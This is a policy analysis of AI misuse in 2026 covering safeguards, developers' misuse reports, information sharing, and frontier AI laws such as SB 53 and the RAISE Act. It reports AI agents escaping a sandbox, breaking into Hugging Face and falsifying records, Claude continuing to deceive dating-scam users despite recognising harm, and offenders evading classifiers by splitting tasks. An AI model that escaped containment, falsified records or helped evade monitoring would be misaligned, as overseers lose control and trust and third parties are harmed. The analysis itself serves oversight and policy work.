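A patient attacker with a valuable target will not stop because one chatbot refuses. A criminal group that expects to earn millions from ransomware, for example, can afford to pay someone to set up an open-weight model. After switching, the group may still need to learn new tools and may get worse answers. It also risks being caught if the first developer monitors its accounts. These drawbacks matter less as weakly protected models become more capable and easier to use.

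A developer should not justify weak safeguards by pointing out that other weakly protected models exist. Stronger safeguards may not stop a professional hacker, who can switch to one of those models, but they may still stop thousands of bored teenagers who wouldn't look for another.

### How long did Mythos stay ahead?

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 relied on the model being far more capable than other companies' models. It could write working exploits for previously unknown flaws without human guidance, and a run could cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. An attacker whom Anthropic turned away could not get the same help from a less careful company while no other company had an equally capable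 model.

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. On that trend, other leading developers would have matched Mythos' ability to exploit flaws in about November.

OpenAI seems to have needed less time. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models found and used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment in July, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. By September 1, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. The companies used different tests, so these dates show when OpenAI reached the same kind of ability, but not exactly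 when it matched Anthropic.

Anthropic itself restricted access to this level of ability for only about two months. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. From then on, apart from the government's suspension, its protection against misuse depended on how well those safeguards worked rather than on restricting public access. The US government later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol.

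For open-weight developers, the date can only be inferred. Hugging Face's experience shows that GLM-5.2 was good at analysing an attack by July, but reading a record of a break-in is much easier than finding new flaws in a hardened browser. The best open-weight models have been some months behind the best closed ones. If that continues and Epoch AI's estimate is right, an open-weight model with the abilities Mythos had in April could arrive around a year after Mythos, or somewhat sooner, and nobody could then limit it to selected organisations.

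A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it. A browser maker that learns of a flaw in April can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may need a year to install one, and some machines will never get it. Restricting Mythos therefore probably helped large software companies more than the organisations that attackers often find easiest to break into. It also favoured the companies that Anthropic selected over competitors that had to wait, although opening access to everyone at once would have let attackers in too.

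### When safeguards stop the defenders

Safeguards can hinder defenders even when they work as intended. To reconstruct the July attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including the attacker's commands and malicious code. The hosted models' filters could not distinguish its investigators from an attacker. The safeguards hindered the investigation but not the agents that had broken in, which were running with some of their usual restrictions relaxed.

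It is unclear which companies' models refused. Bailey names Anthropic and OpenAI, but Hugging Face named no provider. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) refers to an unnamed model from one leading US company.

Refusal benchmarks would not have predicted this outcome. GLM 5.1, the version before the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used, refused more requests than Claude or GPT-5.5 in the AIR-Bench group that includes cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 may refuse less, or an investigator's requests may differ from those in the benchmark. Hosted models may also have separate filters that react to attack code regardless of the user's purpose. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is weak evidence of how often a model refuses legitimate ones.

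Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers send a model similar requests, and the filter blocks 5% of the defenders and 95% of the attackers. It would block 500 defenders and 95 attackers. This might be justified if the attackers could do serious damage and had no other model to use. But if most of them then switched to an open-weight model, the filter would mainly have delayed people trying to repair the damage. These numbers are invented, and a filter given page after page of real attack code would probably make many more mistakes.

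Bailey concludes that the United States needs more capable open-weight models, so that defenders can run models under their own control. Hugging Face is more cautious. It advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own computers before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face's position is more convincing. A developer could spare many defenders these refusals by checking their identity in advance and giving them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This works best for organisations that apply before a break-in, because approval afterwards may take too long. It also doesn't solve the confidentiality problem. Hugging Face's records contained stolen credentials, and it avoided sending them to another company by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

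Open weights do have an advantage there, but attackers can download the same model, a drawback Bailey doesn't weigh. However, attackers and defenders may not need equally capable models. If an older model can analyse an attack well enough, developers could give defenders much of what they need by releasing the weights of models no longer at the frontier, after testing what those models can do without their safeguards.

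## What do developers find out about misuse, and whom do they tell?

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor what people do with it, but loses that ability when it releases the weights. It may catch misuse that the model didn't refuse, close the account and warn others. Outsiders know about this work mainly from what developers choose to report.

### Ways to notice an offender

Anthropic finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. The tools include classifiers, programs that read requests and answers as they pass and flag or block the dangerous ones. Classifiers can check far more traffic than people can, but they have trouble when an offender divides work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian malware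 developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards did worse when the developer split the work into ordinary web-programming tasks across smaller sessions.

Sometimes no single request looks suspicious. A Russian purchasing manager asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all routine documents for a purchasing department. The purpose became clear only in briefings to the manager's director, which described the scheme as a way round European trade controls.

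Staff can review the whole account, including where it connects from, how the customer pays and several weeks of activity. This works less well when an attacker uses an honest customer's account. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist mixed their own requests with those of the keys' owners, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers.

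Investigators also need records, but some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't search the exchanges later. Anthropic found a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide its customers' questions. The customers were dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available.

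Outside tips can reveal misuse that a developer has missed, but they depend on someone outside the company noticing it first. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

None of these methods covers a model running on an offender's own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen models locally. OpenAI learned of this only because the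 user asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports.

Developers also cannot see what happens after a model has answered. In a Cambodian romance scam, the messages that scammers pasted into ChatGPT suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. However, a developer can see an operation while the offender is still planning it, before a social network has anything to detect. Anthropic stopped several influence campaigns before they had built an audience.

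### One dating scam, seen by several companies

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired people for video calls and other tasks a chatbot couldn't do.

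The studio gave different jobs to models from several companies. Anthropic's account shows what each model did, but what the other companies could see is partly inferred from those jobs.

| Company | Its part in the scam | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote the personas' messages | About 2.36 million messages, but not how the studio made money |
| Provider of a small language model | Suggested replies for the hired workers, rated faces and moderated photos | Short pieces of conversation and pictures |
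| Provider of an image model | Made profile pictures | Requests for portraits |
| Apple and Google, as app stores | Distributed the apps | A version that could hide outside payments during review |

The Claude personas sent up to about 94 messages per person on average. That is a lot, but a popular companion app might produce similar traffic, and the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing service. One warning sign was that the studio told the personas never to admit they were automated, though some harmless role-playing apps may do the same.

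In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character anyway, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might have flagged those conversations, but probably not most of the others.

Anthropic banned the accounts, gave the other AI companies the details relevant to them and informed Apple and Google separately. The image model's provider could hardly have recognised the fraud from portraits alone, so it depended on Anthropic to tell it.

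OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company was increasingly catching offenders who appeared to use several AI models.

### What the public reports contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish regularly on misuse, but they report different things.

| Developer | General reports in 2025 and 2026 | Main content | Other companies' tools |
|---|---|---|---|
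| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | Selected operations that used Claude | Usually unnamed, apart from Chinese developers accused of copying Claude |
| OpenAI | February, June and October 2025; February 2026 | Selected operations that used its models | DeepSeek and Qwen named; some others not |
| Google | January and November 2025; February and May 2026; at least one more | Attackers' methods across many tools | Covered as well as Gemini |

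OpenAI has also published shorter reports during 2026, each on one or two operations. In October, for example, it exposed a Russian campaign that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees, not ChatGPT, had produced much of the centre's research, and they apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Measuring misuse by how much text a model wrote would have made this campaign look minor.

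Google has a wider view of attacks because it also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines evidence from Mandiant's cases, Gemini and the group's own research. Google has also reported finding an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it believes AI helped develop the exploit. A company that looked only at conversations with its own chatbot would miss such an exploit if the attacker had used another model.

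Microsoft can also see attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026, it described how attackers had taken over hotel Wi-Fi systems to steal from guests and infect their devices. Anthropic later linked this method to a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A report like Microsoft's helps hotels defend themselves, but readers can't learn from it how often people misuse Microsoft's own AI products.

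xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai do not seem to publish comparable reports, though this is hard to establish for certain, especially for companies that publish mainly in Chinese. The Future of Life Institute lists regular misuse reports among OpenAI's strengths and credits none of these five with any. Its list is incomplete, however, since it doesn't mention Anthropic's reports either. Meta has long reported on networks of fake accounts, but those reports concern its social media platforms more than its AI models.

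Releasing open weights is only a partial excuse for publishing nothing, since open-weight developers can still see what happens on their own hosted services.

Anthropic and OpenAI often leave out the names of other companies' tools. This is reasonable when naming a model would tell criminals where to find weaker safeguards. But if developers never name the model, even after its owner has had time to fix the problem, outsiders can't tell whether offenders keep turning to the same company.

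### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. It might therefore leave out a thousand routine attempts at fraud, even though it describes one unusual drone project at length.

Companies also have to decide what counts as one case. Anthropic's September report lists nine cases of covert influence, but one combines four Russian state-media operations and another combines three Iranian ones. Counting these operations separately would bring the total to fourteen.

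Counting accounts instead can overstate the number of offenders, because one person can use several. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and some of them may have shared an operator. In a different kind of misuse, a single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news.

Anthropic's definition of misuse also includes covert, unauthorised distillation by competitors, which means training one model on another's answers. The company attributes to Alibaba a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Measured by the number of exchanges, this campaign would be far larger than the dating scam. Unauthorised copying can have safety consequences because the original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest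 in stopping it.

The number of published cases depends on how many offenders there are, what share of them the developer catches and what share of those it publishes:

published cases = offenders × share caught × share published.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a developer's models in one year, and the developer catches 10% of them and publishes one in ten of those cases, or 10 in total. The next year only 800 people misuse the models, but the developer catches 25% of them and again publishes one in ten cases, or 20 in total. The number of published cases has doubled even though fewer people misused the models. When published cases rise, developers don't publish the information needed to rule out this explanation.

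What developers find out about misuse depends heavily on where they look. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 biological research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. OpenAI presented ten cases in its June 2025 report and seven in February 2026, but this doesn't mean that misuse fell by 30%.

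Adding the companies' totals would count some offenders twice, because several companies may report the same operation. To calculate an industry rate, researchers would need a common definition, the total amount of use at each company and an estimate of how many offenders each one misses. They would still have no figures for models that people run on their own computers.

### Can a banned user go elsewhere?

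A user banned by one developer can often open an account with another, or return to the first under a new name. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform after its classifier blocked a request related to making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Its customers could still reach Claude through other services.

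The platform also sent competitors' models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Its developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code, because the developers presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another returning offender. OpenAI had exposed this Russian influence operation in October 2024, but a year later it banned a new set of the operation's accounts. The operation had also tried to make videos with other companies' tools.

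In Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about a returning offender led Anthropic to someone using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. This was presumably the same operator, so OpenAI's earlier action had not prevented the use of Claude, but its tip helped Anthropic stop it. Anthropic doesn't say which service the operator used first.

The clearest evidence that safeguards led someone to switch models concerns Z.ai. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's staff tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when its safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model. According to Anthropic, they chose those models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic is describing a competitor, and a company with paid researchers can switch models more easily than most criminals can.

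A campaign may also go ahead after a model refuses to help, and it can be unclear whether the offender used another model. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online, though few people had seen them. The operators may have planned the campaign with another model or on their own.

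These cases show that bans don't reliably carry over, but they don't show how many banned users move. Having to open a new account may put off a casual offender, but professionals can buy access from resellers who maintain large numbers of false accounts. Developers are trying to make returning harder. OpenAI blocked new registrations in connection with a scam centre in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. Neither measure stops a banned user from trying another developer.

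### What companies and governments tell one another

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, formally agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers were not members. Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI's Kenyan tip came through the forum or directly.

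Anthropic reports sharing information about particular operations, such as web domains, network addresses and patterns of behaviour, rather than a common list of banned customers. A list of names and email addresses would do little to stop people who invent new ones. It would also make mistaken bans more serious. If one developer wrongly bans a virologist now, they can still use another company's model, but under a common list they might lose access to all of them.

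Privacy is another obstacle to sharing evidence of misuse. Scammers paste their victims' messages into chatbots, so passing on a conversation can expose those messages to another company. Developers can often avoid this by sharing a scammer's payment details or web domain instead of the conversation.

Competition law also makes companies cautious, because competitors who jointly decide which customers to refuse may appear to be organising a boycott. Sharing evidence and deciding separately is safer. A company that wrongly accuses a customer may be sued, and one that explains exactly how it caught an offender may reveal trade secrets or help the next offender avoid detection. These are good reasons to limit what developers share, but they don't justify silence about a fake dating network whose operators are using another company's model.

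Lack of trust may be the biggest obstacle to sharing information about misuse with companies outside the forum. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai of covertly copying its models, so it is unlikely to tell them how it detects abuse. Yet an offender might turn to these companies' models next.

Developers also decide for themselves when to inform governments. Anthropic says it informs authorities "where appropriate". It did so, for example, when an actor linked to Iran used Claude to prepare targeting recommendations against US naval forces. In its biological cases, it withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries from the public because it did not claim that they meant harm and thought identifying them could endanger them. That is fair to the researchers, but it prevents outside experts from checking whether Anthropic judged the work correctly.

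It is less clear whom a developer should tell when the offender works for a government. Anthropic's account of the Malian surveillance system mentions a ban and new detection measures, but no warning to the country's mobile operators or the people whose calls the system could intercept. Unless Anthropic contacted them privately, they would have had to learn about the system from the public report.

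## Which gaps do current laws close, and which do they leave?

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to warn a government about misuse or about a model that had got out of control. New laws require the largest companies to do so in some cases. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with much the same wording. The European Union has the AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice, and China regulates AI services open to the public.

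### Five sets of rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois enacted its own law on July 6, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

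In all three states, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state columns of the table follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

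| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models; most duties only for large ones | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California | General-purpose models offered in the EU; strictest duties normally above 10²⁵ calculations | Generative AI services open to the public in mainland China |
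| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary | No required safety framework or risk report |
| What only the authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full safety framework and model report; incident reports | Algorithm filing and security assessment |
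| What counts as an incident | Four kinds, three of which require injury or catastrophic harm | Same | Same | Includes death, serious harm to health or property, and serious cybersecurity breaches | No definition for frontier risks |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None specific to frontier risks |
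| Audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None yearly; outside evaluators in many cases | Assessment before release |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines or suspension |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | August 2023 |

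Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. That is fair as far as publication goes, since a framework posted online in California can also be read in Texas.

Whether these laws cover a developer depends on its training compute, which most developers keep secret. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about in the 2025 Transparency Index, so outsiders can often only estimate whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, but a company missing from a list may be below the threshold or may have failed to register, which carries a fine of $1,000 a day.

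### What large developers can no longer do

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model. Deploying means making a model available to others for use, whatever the developer calls the release. The only exception is for outsiders who are mainly developing or evaluating the model. In 2025, Google explained its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the release was "experimental". That would not excuse a delay now if the model is above the law's threshold. OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that claim would have to rest on the legal definition rather than the company's own view.

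However, the report doesn't have to be detailed. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. SB 53 doesn't require it to state how many attempts the testers made, which version they tested or whether the safeguards were on. None of the three state laws requires anything about training data, whereas the EU requires a public summary of it.

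A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would have helped critics who couldn't tell whether companies were correcting their frameworks or weakening them when they replaced one document with another. But no state sets a standard for the justification, so a developer could presumably meet the requirement by saying that its competitors have not paused.

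The definition of catastrophic risk makes it harder for developers to excuse a risk on the grounds that a rival's model poses it too, as several companies' frameworks do. The definition excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that its model's help with a weapon is excluded because a rival's model gives the same help. But the states let developers set their own capability thresholds, so a developer can still write that comparison into them, as Meta did with the word "uniquely".

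In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose it and expects public bodies to check it. The checking is the weaker part, because SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect a developer and lets the developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full version for five years, so a court might eventually see it.

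Illinois law adds an outside auditor, paid by the developer, who gets the unredacted documents. But the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the officials who enforce the law may know less than the auditor.

The public will learn little from the incident reports themselves, because all three states exempt them from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. New York will begin doing so in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

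### Was the July break-in a critical safety incident?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law was in force. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same four clauses, so the result would be the same there from January.

| A critical safety incident is | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
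| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | The models carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, but the known harm was far below the required scale | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents escaped their test environment, and some falsified records | Arguable |

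Under SB 53, harm is catastrophic if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The break-in was a type of event the law covers, since SB 53 lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, but it caused far too little harm to qualify.

The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. It has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and had tried to keep the models contained. In KQED's summary, the models were told to hack but "not told to leave the building". The attorney general could therefore argue that the exception did not apply, and KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation seems too broad.

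The attorney general would still have to show that the agents' deception served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't explain that last phrase. OpenAI could say that agents trying to cheat on a test are a long way from killing 50 people. The attorney general could reply that a model which escapes, picks a target and breaks in without help has shown most of the abilities needed for a catastrophic cyberattack. Either view is reasonable, and no court seems to have decided the point.

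Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, conclude that the break-in "likely falls below" the reporting thresholds of all three states, though the deception clause leaves some doubt. In practice the developer first judges whether an event qualifies, and if it decides that the event doesn't, the state may never hear of it. In this case, according to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials knew something even without a clear duty to report.

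Suppose the deception clause did apply and the clock started on July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the break-in began. The shorter deadline could therefore have mattered, although the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't yet know enough to see how serious it was.

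Even a prompt report might not have protected Hugging Face. It only has to include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use. Covino and colleagues argue that this leaves policymakers without information they can act on. The office that receives the report may share it with other public bodies, but none of the three laws requires anyone to warn a company that could be the next target.

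OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that the EU's rules did not apply. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, of five days after the developer learns that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the rules applied, because the AI Act mainly covers models offered in Europe and the most active model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. That argument would have been weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

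### OpenAI asks California for a wider law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, these would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls. Its general aim, quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, was for the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards".

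The proposed wording fits the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's similar cases well. It would not cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model only filled in a public form. It probably wouldn't cover the model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub either, unless it had put someone's confidential information at risk. A more serious gap is that the wording may not cover the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on July 5, which was not an attack on a third party. The word "could" might cover it, since an agent loose in one company's network can go on to attack another. A clearer rule would count any escape from a test environment as an incident.

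OpenAI had an interest in this change because it had already been criticized for the break-in it disclosed, and a legal duty to disclose would expose its competitors to the same criticism. That interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal, since a rule that binds everyone removes part of the penalty for being candid.

The request came ten days before the legislature's session ended, and no such amendment seems to have passed. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes many other bills, on subjects from chatbots to automated dismissals. Two of the new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create designated verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, which California must set up by 2029. OpenAI supported both. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed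 them, arguing that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The two laws concern who may audit and don't widen the definition of an incident.

Newsom then turned to state agencies, ordering them on September 18 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that the order responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024. One of his objections to that bill was that it applied to models based on their size without enough regard for whether people used them in high-risk settings, but no customer had access to the July models.

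A governor's order can't change a definition in a statute, so the threshold for reporting incidents appears unchanged since July. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the session's bills became final with the September 30 signing deadline. New York may get further without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which could plausibly include smaller incidents.

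Legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Federal action has so far not filled the gap. Covino and colleagues find no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents. They find only a voluntary framework under an executive order, and would like that framework extended to internal use. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that President Trump hosted AI executives in the autumn and said they had all made a "morally binding" agreement on safety, but a moral obligation cannot be enforced in court.

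### A small developer and a foreign one

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $30 million releases the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its legal duties depend on how much computing power it used, not on what the model can do. The table compares two versions of this company with a large foreign developer that also releases its weights.

| Duty | Small developer, 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Small developer, 2 × 10²⁶ | Large foreign developer, 2 × 10²⁶ |
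|---|---|---|---|
| Basic report with each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Report on risk from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Fine under the state laws for breaking these duties | No | No | Yes |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk, if offered there | Normally yes | Normally yes | Normally yes |

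A small developer above the threshold has to publish little more than its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. It doesn't have to test for dangerous abilities. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines in all three states apply only to large developers, so these laws set no penalty for a small developer that breaks them. The attorney general may be able to use other laws.

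The legislators did this because a startup might have to spend money on lawyers and auditors that it needs for its product, and because the most capable models have so far mostly come from rich companies. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions. It will have to consider that a given ability tends to need less computing power each year, because training methods improve and developers can copy abilities from another company's model. A threshold that covers every dangerous model today may therefore miss some next year.

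Someone who downloads a frontier model and trains away its refusals has no duties as a frontier developer. Only those who have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold count as frontier developers, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer's report describes the model with its safeguards, and nobody has to report on the altered version.

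New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but California's SB 53 has no such clause. It treats anyone who trains a frontier model, anywhere, as a frontier developer, and defines deployment as making the model available to others for use, modification or copying. That includes publishing weights that Californians can download. SB 53 would therefore seem to require a large developer in Hangzhou or Paris to produce a framework, issue a report with each new model and give notice of critical incidents. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory that earns almost nothing can qualify as large if it belongs to a high-revenue group.

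A court might read SB 53 more narrowly, since states have limited power to regulate conduct abroad. The law would also be hard to enforce there. California can sue a company that has customers or property in the United States, but a developer with neither could ignore a $1 million fine, and its weights would stay online. Several developers without published frameworks, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are foreign companies with open-weight models, though it is not public whether each meets both thresholds.

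### Do the fines reward vague promises?

California's fines for breaking a framework depend on what the developer chose to promise in it. One company might promise to finish its cyberattack tests before any employee uses a new model, while another promises to test "as appropriate". If both finish testing a week after employees start using their new models, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

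The fine gives companies little reason to be vague. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, and for the leading developers it is negligible. But a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and lets the state's lawyers demand internal documents, so a company's lawyers will reasonably ask why it should promise more than it has to. New York's wording discourages vagueness a little, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. Illinois's audits won't fix vague frameworks, since auditors mainly check whether a company has done what it promised.

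OpenAI may be an example. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new document serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

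The highest risk tiers for cyberattacks and biology in OpenAI's new governance framework closely match the Critical thresholds in its older Preparedness Framework, but the consequences of reaching them are less definite. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but doesn't state what must happen to such a model during training. OpenAI also says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and handles possible incidents "as appropriate".

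The events of the summer show how hard such statements are to enforce. The document, which OpenAI published on May 28, at about the time its agents first reached the internet, describes model execution as sandboxed, with outgoing connections restricted by default. The agents' escape doesn't prove that OpenAI violated the document, because OpenAI did have a sandbox and the agents found a way out. OpenAI could likewise maintain that staff handled the June 27 alert as they thought appropriate when they let the test continue.

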